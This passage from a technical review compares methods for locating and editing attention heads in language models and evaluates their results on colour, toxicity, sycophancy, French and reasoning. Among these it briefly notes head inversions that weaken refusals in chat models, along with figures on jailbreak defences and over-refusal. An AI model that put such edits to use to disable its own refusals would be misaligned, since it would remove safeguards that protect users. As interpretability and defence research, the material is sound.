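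Wang and colleagues applied the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, using 12,647 mostly yes-or-no questions about images. Removing the ten most positive heads from LLaVA lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, while removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. Removing the ten most negative heads raised accuracy to 88.5%. Some of that gain may come from overfitting, because they scored the heads on the same questions they used for testing.

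The paper partly addresses this concern by scoring heads on random subsets of the questions, then amplifying the positive heads and weakening the negative ones in a test on the full set. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points when heads were scored on 10% of the questions, 4.9 points with 20%, and 5.5 points with all of them. The paper calls the 10% result comparable to the full one, which is generous given that the gain is about half as large, but a few thousand questions do seem to be enough.

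Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, reuse the replacement step and argue that it creates fewer unnatural inputs for later layers than zeroing does. This advantage is unclear, because each head has its own block of the output matrix and the short vectors of different heads therefore don't share a coordinate system. Passing the average of the other heads' vectors through one head's block produces an arbitrary vector that need not resemble the head's normal output. Averages of unrelated vectors are also short. In a layer of 32 heads, the average of 31 unrelated vectors of equal length would be about 5.6 times shorter than each of them, so the replacement may differ little from zeroing. Substituting the head's own average output over many prompts would avoid both problems.

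The 2026 paper also extends the scoring from the probability of a single word to any measure of the model's answer, such as the overlap between a generated caption and a human one. The same scoring would work with the number of colour words in a caption, which is what a colour edit is meant to change.

Testing heads one at a time takes a lot of compute. For a model with 1,024 heads, each question needs 1,025 forward passes (one for each head and one for the unedited model), so all 12,647 questions need about 13 million. Generating whole captions takes more compute, because each new token needs its own pass.

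The test can also miss heads that have a backup. Suppose that without two particular heads, a rival answer's logit is 2 higher than the correct answer's, and that each head adds 6 to the correct answer's logit. With both heads active, the correct answer leads by 10 and has a probability of almost 100% against its rival. Removing either head cuts the lead to 4 and the probability to 98%, while removing both cuts the probability to 12%. Tested one at a time, each head looks almost irrelevant, although the model needs at least one of them to favor the correct answer.

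### Restoring a head's output

Activation patching reverses the logic of removal. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted version that makes it fail, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied in from the clean run. The score is the recovery:

effect = logit(correct answer, patched run) − logit(correct answer, corrupted run)

Removal tests whether the model needs a component, and patching tests whether restoring that component is enough to bring back the answer.

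The hard part of patching is making the pairs of inputs. In *V-SEAM*, Wang and colleagues changed one element of an image, such as the color of an object from red to green, using tools that outline the object and repaint only that region. They inspected the edited images, discarded about 10%, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly for the original image and incorrectly for the altered one. They patched whole attention and MLP blocks because patching every head at every token would have taken too much compute.

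Nam and colleagues applied this technique, which they call causal mediation analysis, to single heads. They gave the model ten example word pairs, such as words with their opposites, followed by a new word whose partner it had to supply. They then corrupted the prompt by shuffling the example answers. If inserting a head's output from the unshuffled prompt restored the right completion, the head carried information about the task. They point out that open-ended tasks lack such templates, since even two problems from the same mathematics collection may have no common form.

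Patching can also miss heads that matter for concept editing. The red and green versions of an image both prompt a colour word, so patching between them can find heads that affect which colour the model names. But a head that makes the model mention colour at all may write the same thing in both runs, and copying its output from one to the other would then change nothing. Finding that head would require pairs in which only one input leads the model to mention a colour.

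### Learning a gate for every head

Causal Head Gating, the method of Nam and colleagues, multiplies each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1. An optimiser adjusts all the gates together so that the model predicts the target text as well as possible. The model's weights stay fixed, unlike in the gating experiment of Voita and colleagues.

Prediction alone cannot identify heads that don't matter. If a head has no effect on the text, the optimiser has no reason to move its gate, which may stay near 1 and look important. Nam and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes every gate slightly in one direction:

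loss = −Σ log P(y | x, G) − λ Σ logit(G)

Here x is a prompt, y is the target text, and the last sum runs over all heads. The term logit(G) = log(G/(1 − G)) is clipped so that it pushes the gates only weakly. A positive λ pushes them towards 1 and a negative λ towards 0. The procedure has four steps.

1. Fit the gates with λ = 0 to obtain a common starting point.
2. From there, fit them again with λ > 0. Call the result G⁺. A gate that closes despite the push to open belongs to a head that harms the predictions.
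3. Return to the starting point and fit with λ < 0. Call the result G⁻. A gate that stays open despite the push to close belongs to a head that helps.
4. Compare the two values for each head. If the gate simply goes where λ pushes it, the head is irrelevant.

With invented gate values, the three scores look like this:

| Role of the head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation, G⁻ | Interference, 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevance, G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
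|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Interfering | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Irrelevant | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

One passage of the paper misprints the irrelevance score as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), which would be close to zero for all three of these heads. The misprinted score is high only when a gate closes under pressure to open and opens under pressure to close, a contradictory case that Nam and colleagues say is rare.

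The method needs only prompts with target text. It learns one number per head, so fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of weights. Nam and colleagues tested it on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using problems in syntax, common sense and mathematics. To check the scores, they switched heads off in score order. The target text became less likely when they switched off facilitating heads, changed little in likelihood with irrelevant heads off, and became more likely with interfering heads off.

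A single fit is an unreliable guide to any one head. Nam and colleagues repeated each fit from ten random starts. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one run, but on the syntax problems no more than 1.5% of the heads in any model were facilitating in every run. On the mathematics problems, that share was 18% to 38%, depending on the model. They suggest that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that each fit finds one of these sets. Whether a head matters then depends on which others are active. The backup heads that single-head removal overlooks may therefore appear in some runs and not in others, so a practitioner should run several fits.

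The gates also range only from 0 to 1, so they do not test the inversions and amplifications that head editing uses. Predicting a caption requires grammar as well as colours, and fitting the gates on a single dataset marks heads for both as facilitating. To separate such components, Nam and colleagues also fit the gates contrastively on two datasets at once, lowering the loss on one and raising it on the other. They used this method to disable learning from examples while keeping the ability to follow instructions, and the reverse. The gates carried over to tasks outside the fit, though unevenly. On a held-out task of turning singular words into plurals, gates meant to disable instruction following cut accuracy from 98% to 0% when the model was given an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% when it was given examples. Gates meant to disable learning from examples cut accuracy to 0% with examples,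 but also to 21% with an instruction. Captions with and without colour words could serve as the two datasets for a colour edit, though Nam and colleagues did not try this.

### Matching the method to the data

Ranking heads by cosine takes little compute and can make a causal test practical by reducing the number of heads to test. On 200 examples, testing all 1,024 heads one at a time takes 205,000 passes, while testing only the 50 with the highest cosines takes 10,200. However, the causal test then misses any relevant head outside those 50. The table lists what each method needs, including the word-list method, SOMP.

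| Method | Starting material | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained share (SOMP) | A word list and some prompts | One pass per prompt, plus a fit for each head | Heads whose output only later layers turn into words; whether a head raises or lowers the words' scores |
| Cosine with a concept vector (SAMD) | Examples of the concept, preferably with contrasting ones, or a ready-made vector | One pass per prompt | Parts of a concept that lie in other directions; how much a head writes |
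| Probe for each head | Labelled examples with and without the property | One pass per example, plus a small classifier for each head | Whether the model uses the information |
| Replacing one head at a time | A task with a score for each answer | One pass per head and example, or more for long answers | Heads with a backup |
| Activation patching | Matched pairs that differ in one respect | One pass per patched head and pair, plus the clean and corrupted runs | Whatever the two inputs have in common |
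| Causal Head Gating | Prompts with target text | Three short training runs, repeated from several random starts | What a head writes; in a single fit, alternative sets of heads |

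## Choosing the edit and its strength

After choosing the heads, a researcher must decide how to edit their outputs and how strongly. The crudest edit sets the outputs to zero, while the most selective edits change only the part of each output that relates to the concept. For any edit that rescales a head, a short calculation gives a first estimate of how much the edit will change the words the model produces.

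### From α to a probability

Suppose a head contributes c to a token's score. After the edit it contributes αc, so the score changes by

αc − c = (α − 1)c

if the later layers and the final normalisation behave as before. For several heads, c is the sum of their contributions. Because the softmax exponentiates scores, the edit multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected rival by e^((α − 1)c). If the token starts at probability p and has one rival, its new probability is

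p′ = p·e^((α − 1)c) / (p·e^((α − 1)c) + 1 − p)

The table uses c = 1.5, the value for the invented colour head at the start.

| α | Change in score | New probability from 0.5 | From 0.99 | From 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | +1.5 | 0.82 | 0.998 | 0.04 |
| 5 | +6 | 0.998 | over 0.999 | 0.80 |

The same edit can change one output word but not another, depending on how probable each word was before the edit. If "pink" starts with a probability of 0.99, inverting one head lowers it only to 0.83, and a program that always picks the most probable token still prints "pink". Also inverting a second head with the same contribution lowers the probability to 0.20. The number of heads and the size of α can therefore partly substitute for each other.

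### What the calculation leaves out

Later layers may compensate for the edit, which researchers call self-repair. If the colour head adds 1.5 to the score of "pink", but a later head adds 1 whenever the colour head is zeroed, zeroing the colour head lowers the score by only 0.5. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studies whether models can detect vectors added to their activations. Removing the five heads that contributed most in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. The paper calls this consistent with self-repair, though the information may have been spread over many heads from the start.

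Later layers can also magnify an edit. If an MLP block turns the colour head's output into further support for "pink", zeroing the head removes that support as well.

The final normalisation can change the result of an edit even when no later layer reacts. It rescales the final vector to a standard length before the unembedding matrix turns it into scores. Suppose the head contributes 0.5 to a word's lead over its rival and everything else contributes 4. With the normalisation scale fixed, zeroing the head would cut the lead from 4.5 to 4. But if the head wrote a long vector, removing it may shrink the final vector to 80% of its former length. Normalisation then enlarges what remains, giving a lead of 4/0.8 = 5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that in the small model Pythia-160M, zeroing a head that directly favoured the correct token could widen that token's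 lead in this way.

### Zeroing, averaging and inverting

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output as a = μ + δ, where μ is its average over a reference dataset and δ is what the head adds for the current input. Zeroing the output removes both parts, while replacing it with its average removes only δ. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), using the average is less likely than zeroing to give later layers inputs that never occur in normal operation.

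Replacing a head's output with its average can fail to suppress a concept. If the colour head contributes 1.5 to the score for "pink" on this prompt and 0.5 on average, replacement lowers the score by 1, and a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27. If the head contributes 1.5 on every prompt, replacement leaves the score unchanged. SOMP can select such heads because it does not subtract the mean before ranking.

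How much it matters whether a head's output is zeroed or replaced with its average depends on the head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two edits on the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. GSM8K scores fell by 40.6 with zeroing and 36.3 with averages, and arithmetic scores fell by 60.2 and 55.4. These differences are within the variation between runs, so most of what these heads contributed must have depended on the input. However, in a pilot on a smaller reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* found that replacement with averages often failed to distinguish important groups of heads from unimportant ones.

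*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses a formula that covers all these cases:

a′ = b + α(a − b)

Here b is a reference output. Setting b = 0 gives ordinary rescaling. If b = μ, setting α to 0 replaces the head's output with its average, and setting α to −1 reverses only what the head adds for the current input. The study sets b to the head's output with some of its attention links masked, and varies α from 0 to 3. Basile and colleagues and Su and colleagues both use b = 0, so their inversions also reverse the constant part of the output.

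Inverting heads can work better than zeroing them when you edit only a few, because the rest of the model may also raise the concept's score. Suppose the selected heads add 3 to the score of "pink" and the rest of the model adds another 3. Zeroing the selected heads leaves a score of 3, whereas inverting them leaves 0. Inversion also avoids most of the normalisation effect if the heads' combined output is roughly at right angles to the rest of the final vector, because reversing that output leaves the vector's total length nearly unchanged.

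The drawback of inverting a head is that it does more than remove the head's contribution. If a head writes "France", zeroing it removes its evidence for France, but inverting it adds evidence against France, which favours other answers, including other countries. A fall in accuracy after inversion therefore doesn't show how well the model would do without the head.

The best value differs between models and need not be −1. Su and colleagues searched for the value that best weakened refusals in three chat models and settled on −1.7 for Llama-2, −0.7 for Qwen and −0.8 for Gemma.

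### Amplification and a single number for the whole set

An edit moves a head's output by |α − 1| times its usual length. Inversion (α = −1) moves it by twice that length, and α = 5 moves it by four times that length. Basile and colleagues chose α = 5 for captions after trying values from 2 to 8.

Su and colleagues call their version of the edit Scalar Attention Module Intervention (SAMI) and use s instead of α for the single factor shared by all the selected heads. Because s is the only number to tune, finding a good value takes few trials. But the shared factor cannot correct mistakes in the selection of heads. If one selected head promotes the concept and another suppresses it by the same amount, their direct effects cancel at every value of s.

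SAMI can be stored in the weights because a head's last step is a matrix multiplication. Head h multiplies its short vector z_h by its own block W_h of the output matrix, so

s · (W_h z_h) = (s · W_h) z_h

and multiplying the block by s once gives the same result as multiplying the output on every pass. In Mistral-7B, each block has 128 × 4,096 = 524,288 weights, and inverting a head means flipping their signs. A stored edit adds no running cost, but it applies to every prompt and every token until someone reverses it.

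The same algebra allows a separate factor for each number in z_h. Unlike a single factor, separate factors change the direction of the head's output. *ASGuard* (2025) learns separate factors to defend models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and also merges them into the output matrix. Separate factors did not help in *AttentionSwitch* (2026), another jailbreak defence, which compares both options on five models. With one positive factor per head, the models rejected 96.6% of attacks and wrongly refused 10.1% of harmless requests, compared with 96.2% and 12.7% with separate factors.

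*AttentionSwitch* also suggests that 1% of heads may not be enough for every purpose. Scaling 1% of heads blocked 81.7% of attacks on average and scaling 20% blocked 98.1%, while the share of benign requests that passed fell only from 98.5% to 97.2%.

#### Why extreme amplification repeats words

To improve reasoning, Su and colleagues used a factor of 1.4 for one model and 1.2 for another. To make Gemma-2-2B mention a concept more, they tried factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and chose 10,000. The edited model repeated its entry for San Francisco several times when asked for five cities in California. When they amplified the safety heads of a chat model, it produced long runs of "safety", "saf" and "cert".

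Normalisation explains much of this. Let the final vector be u + s·a, where a is the combined output of the selected heads and u is everything else. If u is 100 times as long as a, then at s = 5 the amplified output is still a small part of the total. At s = 10,000 it is 100 times as long as u, and almost nothing of u remains after normalisation. The scores then depend on which unembedding rows align with a, even if the corresponding tokens don't fit the grammar or the prompt. The next position produces nearly the same result, and the heads can now also attend to the words that their amplification just produced. Extreme amplification works like a logit lens on the selected heads, which would explain fragments such as "saf".

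The Gemma-2 answers stayed grammatical even at a factor of 10,000, probably because that model family also normalises each attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream. With this normalisation, a very large factor makes the selected heads outweigh the other heads in their layer, but not the rest of the model. The formula for the edited stream is therefore only approximate for Gemma-2.

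### Adding a vector instead of rescaling

Rescaling multiplies what a head already writes, so scaling a colour head by 5 has no effect where the head writes nothing. Adding a fixed vector, as in Inference-Time Intervention, shifts the head's output in the same direction on every prompt. This can introduce a property that the head wasn't writing, but it also shifts the output on prompts where the property doesn't fit.

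Like many concept vectors, the added vector is usually the difference between averages over two sets of examples, so it reflects every way in which the sets differ. If the negative film reviews in a dataset discuss horror films more often than the positive ones do, adding the vector pushes the output towards horror as well as criticism.

### LocUS: editing a subspace of each head

*Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by restricting the vector to directions associated with a list of words. Its method, Localized Unembedding Steering (LocUS), has five steps.

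1. Build the word list by comparing how often words occur in examples with and without the property. The 70 most distinctive words from each side give a list of about 140.
2. Run SOMP on every head with a budget of 50 words and compute the explained share. The formula in *Locus* does not subtract the mean.
3. Keep the heads whose share exceeds the mean over all heads by more than two standard deviations.
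4. Find the concept's directions inside each remaining head. Since D[j] · (W_h z_h) = (W_hᵀ D[j]) · z_h, the vector W_hᵀ D[j] is the direction in the head's short vector that raises the score of word j. After adjusting these directions for the final normalisation, the method uses SOMP again to pick 20 of them.
5. Compute the difference of averages s_h, pointing from examples with the property towards examples without it, and keep only its projection onto those 20 directions:

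   z_h′ = z_h + β · P_h s_h

   P_h is the projection and β sets the strength.

A head's short vector has 128 numbers in the 7B and 8B models, so the edit can change 16% of its dimensions. If s_h is (−2, 0, 1) and the word directions span only the first two coordinates, the head receives β · (−2, 0, 0), without the unrelated third component.

The cut-off replaces a choice of k with a rule, and it selected 32 to 49 heads per model and task, at most 5.1% of the total. But the cut-off is relative, so it could select heads even in a model where none specialises in the concept. The heads it selected also encode much besides the concept. For film reviews in DeepSeek-7B, the top head had an explained share of only 11%, and its first words were "film", "movie" and "shows". The second head's first words were "really", "terrible" and "quite". A word list built automatically from the examples can therefore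 include differences that the projection is meant to exclude. Tallini and colleagues note that a user can remove unwanted words from the list, and they did some filtering by hand for toxicity.

#### Tests on three properties

The main experiments used Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Llama-8B. For toxicity, the models answered prompts designed to elicit offensive text, and a classifier measured the share of toxic answers. For sentiment, the models continued the first eight tokens of 1,000 film reviews, and the edit was meant to turn positive continuations negative. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100.

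The comparison included three other methods. Difference of means (DoM) edits whole layers, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) chooses heads with probes, and SMH picks one layer and then the heads in it that best match the steering vector. Lower values are better throughout the table. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, here the openings of Wikipedia articles.

| Task and model | Unedited | DoM | ITI | SMH | LocUS | Perplexity, unedited → LocUS |
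|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral | 0.237 | 0.060 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 7.2 → 8.2 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek | 0.241 | 0.042 | 0.332 | 0.016 | 0.026 | 10.7 → 13.5 |
| Toxicity, Llama | 0.132 | 0.028 | 0.145 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 9.4 → 14.3 |
| Positive reviews, Mistral | 0.630 | 0.254 | 0.444 | 0.552 | 0.009 | 6.8 → 11.6 |
| Positive reviews, DeepSeek | 0.658 | 0.365 | 0.202 | 0.450 | 0.007 | 8.3 → 13.8 |
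| Positive reviews, Llama | 0.675 | 0.318 | 0.185 | 0.518 | 0.119 | 8.5 → 13.6 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 7.2 → 8.7 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 14.9 | 10.7 → 20.4 |
| Sycophancy, Llama | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 9.4 → 11.4 |

LocUS had the best result in seven of the nine cases and beat ITI in eight. Tallini and colleagues explain the advantage over ITI by noting that probes could detect the properties in many heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly in the words' directions. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.006 of the unedited models' accuracy. No method reduced Llama's sycophancy by more than one point.

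For each method, the researchers chose the strength setting with the best target score among those that kept MMLU at 99% or more of its original value and no more than doubled perplexity. LocUS raised perplexity much more than the other methods did, using nearly all of the allowed increase for sycophancy in DeepSeek. In Mistral's film reviews, DoM raised perplexity only from 6.8 to 6.9. The table therefore compares methods that lost different amounts of fluency, and LocUS's lead would probably shrink if they all had to stay equally fluent.

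The projection's own contribution is also less clear than *Locus* claims. Tallini and colleagues tested the selected heads without it and report that the full method did worse in only one case, film reviews in Llama. Their figures show that it also did worse on toxicity in Mistral and Llama and on sycophancy in Llama. The toxicity score in Mistral was 0.003 with head selection alone and 0.020 with the projection added. The projection helped most with sycophancy in DeepSeek, where it lowered the score from 31.5 to 14.9. It also preserved slightly more MMLU accuracy in six of the nine cases. Head selection seems to account for most of the effect, but the ablation includes no randomly chosen heads to confirm this.

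Two other tests suggest that the result holds beyond one dataset or model size. When fitted on toxic comments written by people, the method reduced toxicity on the original prompts by 75% to 99%, compared with 60% to 89% for DoM. In DeepSeek-67B, it selected about 3% of the 6,080 heads, and the share of positive reviews fell from 0.652 to 0.009, while perplexity rose from 5.8 to 9.2. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a property that shows up in word choice.

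### Which token positions to edit

Basile et al. and Su et al. rescale a head at every position, including those in the prompt, which changes how the model represents the question as well as how it words the answer. LocUS edits only the last position of the text so far. Each new token is in that position when the model processes it, so the edit affects the whole answer but leaves the earlier prompt positions unchanged. However, LocUS computes its vector from averages over prompt positions, so the vector may fit the positions it edits less well.

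For vision-language models, Basile and colleagues propose, as future work, switching heads off only over the image tokens to leave text understanding intact.

A more basic mistake is to edit at the wrong point in the computation. Some code zeroes a slice of the attention block's final output as if it belonged to one head. By then the output matrix has mixed the heads, so the slice contains contributions from all of them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this shortcut with the correct edit on a copying task. The head rankings from the two edits had a correlation of 0.057, and their top fives had no head in common.

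### Models whose heads share keys and values

A head computes its attention weights by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier position. In models with grouped-query attention, such as Qwen2.5-7B, heads share only their keys and values, which the model caches while it generates text.

An edit to the cached values affects every head in the group, unlike an edit to one head's output. In Qwen2.5-7B, doubling one set of values doubles the outputs of seven heads, even if only one of them outputs information about colours.

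V-Steer, the method in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, makes a model follow a system instruction over a conflicting user instruction by multiplying the system instruction's cached values by 3.5 and the user instruction's by 0.25. It edits the cached values shared by a group of heads if any head in the group favours the user's instruction, so it also changes heads that didn't need correction. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing all heads gave slightly higher accuracy than editing selected heads, but 0.29% of answers collapsed into repetition, compared with 0.02% for selected heads.

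### Changing where a head looks

Other edits change a head's attention weights instead of its output. *COMPASS* (2025), which aims to reduce made-up statements, adds a number b to a head's raw attention scores for the supplied context. This multiplies the corresponding weights by e^b before the softmax rescales all weights to sum to one.

Because the softmax rescales the weights to sum to 1, multiplying an attention weight differs from multiplying a value vector. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.1 to an instruction and 0.9 to everything else. Multiplying the first weight by 5 gives 0.5 and 0.9, which the softmax rescales to 0.36 and 0.64, so the head also takes in less of the other text. Multiplying the instruction's value vector by 5 has the same effect as raising its weight to 0.5 while leaving the other weight at 0.9. However strong the attention edit, the head still outputs a weighted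 average of its existing value vectors, so it cannot write the opposite of a concept or ten thousand times the usual amount.

Attention edits therefore suit questions about which part of the input the model should use. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, direct attention towards the statements that determine a program's output in deliberately obfuscated code. *Gaze Heads* (2026) redirects 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B towards one panel of a picture strip to change which panel the model describes. Redirecting other heads succeeded in only about 4% to 15% of cases, however strong the edit. Neither edit makes a model mention colours less in general.

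*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* compares attention edits with V-Steer. Attention edits made models follow the system instruction in 58% to 79% of conflicts, less often than V-Steer in every setting. They also raised the time per token on Llama-3.1-8B from 10.3 to 24.7 milliseconds, while V-Steer took 10.4. Attention edits are slower because they need the full table of attention weights, which fast attention programs such as FlashAttention never store. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by editing the keys before the model computes the weights. *PRISM-Δ* (2026) extends the approach to keys and values together, with a separate strength for each head.

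The values also seem to matter more than the attention weights when researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines a vector that controls refusals. Restoring every head's original attention weights while leaving the vector in place did little to weaken its effect. Removing the vector from the inputs to the heads' value computations weakened the effect much more, producing 73% of the reduction that came from undoing all the changes to the values.

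## Results in text models

Basile and colleagues tested whether an edit is targeted by inverting the heads in Mistral-7B that SOMP ranked highest for country names, then asking the model trivia questions. If these heads specialise in countries, inverting them should damage answers that are countries much more than other answers.

### Country names in trivia answers

Country names make up just over 6% of the answers in the TriviaQA test questions, so an edit that ruined every country answer would lower the average over the whole dataset by only about 6%. Questions with country answers therefore need a separate score from the rest. Basile and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. For example, "United Kingdom" scores 0.5 when the correct answer is "United States", because half the words in each name match. They divided each group's score by the unedited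 model's score on that group.

When 8 or more heads were inverted, the score for country answers dropped noticeably, while the score for other answers declined more slowly. Inverting random heads from the same layers had little effect on either score. Inverting the heads with the highest mean logits for country names lowered both scores similarly, so the model evidently depends on those heads to answer trivia questions in general. Basile and colleagues plot these results without listing the numbers, so the gap between the two scores is hard to state precisely.

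Editing even perfectly chosen heads would probably cause some damage to the other answers because, as Basile and colleagues note, the two groups of questions cover overlapping subjects. For example, a model may use the fact that Paris is in France to name the river that flows through Paris.

The paper reports only F1, which also doesn't show what the model output instead of the correct country. If it gave a city, the edit probably suppresses country names as a category, but if it gave the wrong country, the edit may only disturb the choice between countries. Counting the country names in the edited model's answers would distinguish these cases.

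### Offensive text

For toxicity, Basile and colleagues used two sets of prompts that tend to draw harmful text from language models: RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), taken from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), made up of purpose-built test cases. They inverted the heads that best matched a list of offensive words from Mistral's responses. They then used a classifier to count toxic responses, and separately counted offensive words left out of that list. In the table, 1 is the unedited model's level, and the random columns give the median of ten sets of heads.

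| Prompts | Heads inverted | Toxic responses, SOMP | Toxic responses, logit lens | Toxic responses, random | Held-out words, SOMP | Held-out words, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
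| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

Inverting 32 selected heads removed about a third of the toxic responses on RTP and half on TET. Inverting random heads from the same layers left toxicity about the same or raised it, so the reduction depends on which heads are selected. The advantage over the logit lens is less consistent. It is large on TET with 32 heads, only 0.05 on RTP with 32 heads, and slightly negative on TET with 8. The 0.05 difference may well be chance, since the middle half of the random results on RTP with 32 heads runs from 1.00 to 1.22.

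The counts of held-out words fell too, except on RTP with 8 heads, where the count didn't change even though toxic responses fell by 17%. This supports the claim that the edit affects more than the listed words. However, the paper says only that the two lists share no keywords, so different forms of the same swear word could appear in both. The random result for 16 heads on RTP also contains a misprint, since its median of 1.13 lies outside its interquartile range of 1.03 to 1.12.

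The wording of the RTP prompts makes the result harder to interpret. Basile and colleagues put the instruction "Please complete the text, but don't say anything nice" before each one, so an edit that merely made Mistral worse at following the instruction would also have made its responses less toxic. This can't explain the whole effect, because the TET prompts had no added instruction and toxicity fell further on them. But the RTP figures don't show how much the edit would reduce toxicity in ordinary use.

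The paper reports no test of fluency or general ability for the toxicity edits, which is a larger gap in the evidence. A response that breaks down into harmless nonsense or ignores the prompt counts as a success on both measures. The comparison with random heads only partly addresses this. It shows that inverting 32 heads does not automatically make text less toxic, but the selected heads could still matter more for fluency than random ones. Tallini and colleagues measured fluency in their toxicity tests, but their edit adds a vector instead of inverting heads.

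The results are also relative to the unedited model. Without that model's number of toxic responses, a reader cannot tell whether a ratio of 0.66 means a fall from 60% to 40% or from 3% to 2%. Basile and colleagues used separate trivia questions for selection and evaluation, but they do not describe doing the same with the toxicity prompts.

### From French to English

Su and colleagues obtained a much larger change by inverting only five heads of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. They chose the five whose outputs best matched the direction for French in a sparse autoencoder. The inversion reduced the share of replies in French from 85.35% to 1.66% on the 3,188 validation questions of FQuAD, a French question-answering dataset.

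For comparison, Su and colleagues steered the model with the autoencoder's French direction itself, adding a negative multiple of it to the model's activations. The best result was 3.98% of answers in French, or about 127. They had to search for a good multiple, first coarsely and then finely, starting from a recommended value of −122, whereas for the heads they used their default factor of −1. Both methods start from the same direction, so the comparison is a fair test of the two kinds of edit. The gap of 74 answers is small, and both methods nearly eliminate French, so avoiding the search may be the more useful advantage of editing heads.

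A reply in broken text would also lower the share of French, and Su and colleagues do not report whether the English answers were correct. In their example, when asked in French what the current language was, the unedited model replied in French that it was French. The edited model replied in fluent English but incorrectly said that the prompt was in English, so the edit had changed the content of the answer as well as its language.

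All five heads are in the later layers of the network. Su and colleagues see this as support for earlier findings that multilingual models work mainly in English internally and translate near the end. The result fits that theory, but heads that set the output language might be in later layers even if the theory is wrong. English is also a natural fallback for a model trained mostly on English text, whatever happens in its earlier layers.

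### When suppression produces false answers

Su and colleagues show only single conversations, without counts, for the other three autoencoder concepts, "dog", "San Francisco" and "yelling". They say French is the only one of the four whose presence they can quantify. That seems too pessimistic, since a program could easily count how often a model writes "dog" or "San Francisco".

When asked which animal barks, the unedited Gemma-2-2B named the dog. With the five "dog" heads inverted, it named the hummingbird and added that excited or courting butterflies can bark too. The output was grammatical and did not contain the word "dog", so a simple word count would rate the edit a complete success even though the model confidently stated something false. The edit lowered the score of the one obvious answer but did not make the model decline to answer, so it produced the next most probable tokens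 instead.

The San Francisco example is harder to explain this way, because the model could have answered correctly without naming San Francisco. The unedited model listed Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego, Sacramento and San Jose as five cities in California. An edit that suppressed only San Francisco would have left the other four, and the model could have added Fresno. Instead, the edited model listed New York City, which it described as "a city in another country", followed by London, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Antonio. Only Los Angeles is in California.

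Su and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder direction labelled "San Francisco" is too coarse and also represents related concepts. The heads could contribute just as much to the edit's side effects, since a head that writes "San Francisco" may well write other facts about California. Either way, an accurate label for a direction doesn't guarantee that the edit will affect only the labelled concept.

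Editing the heads for "yelling" stopped the model from yelling but not from using the word. The prompt, in capital letters, invited the model to yell along, and the unedited model did. The edited model said that yelling is a powerful way to express oneself but that people should use it responsibly, and proposed a more constructive approach. It used the word "yelling" twice in two sentences, so a word count would have recorded an increase in the concept. Researchers who edit heads for a behaviour therefore need to measure the behaviour itself.

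### Amplified reasoning

Damaging a model can suppress a concept, but it is less likely to raise the model's score on a test of ability. Su and colleagues amplified five "reasoning" heads in each of two models and tested them on GSM8K. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B improved from 84.61% to 85.44%, and the base version of Gemma-7B from 54.36% to 56.71%. The mean of these gains matches the 1.6% improvement reported in the paper's abstract, which is unchanged in the 2026 conference version.

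The paper gives no error bars, but they are easy to estimate. The four percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,319, the size of the standard GSM8K test set. For a model that solves a share p of n problems, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 1.0 points for Llama and 1.4 for Gemma.

| Model | Unedited | Amplified | Gain in points | Gain in problems | Standard error of one score |
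|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.61% | 85.44% | 0.83 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 54.36% | 56.71% | 2.35 | 31 | 1.4 |

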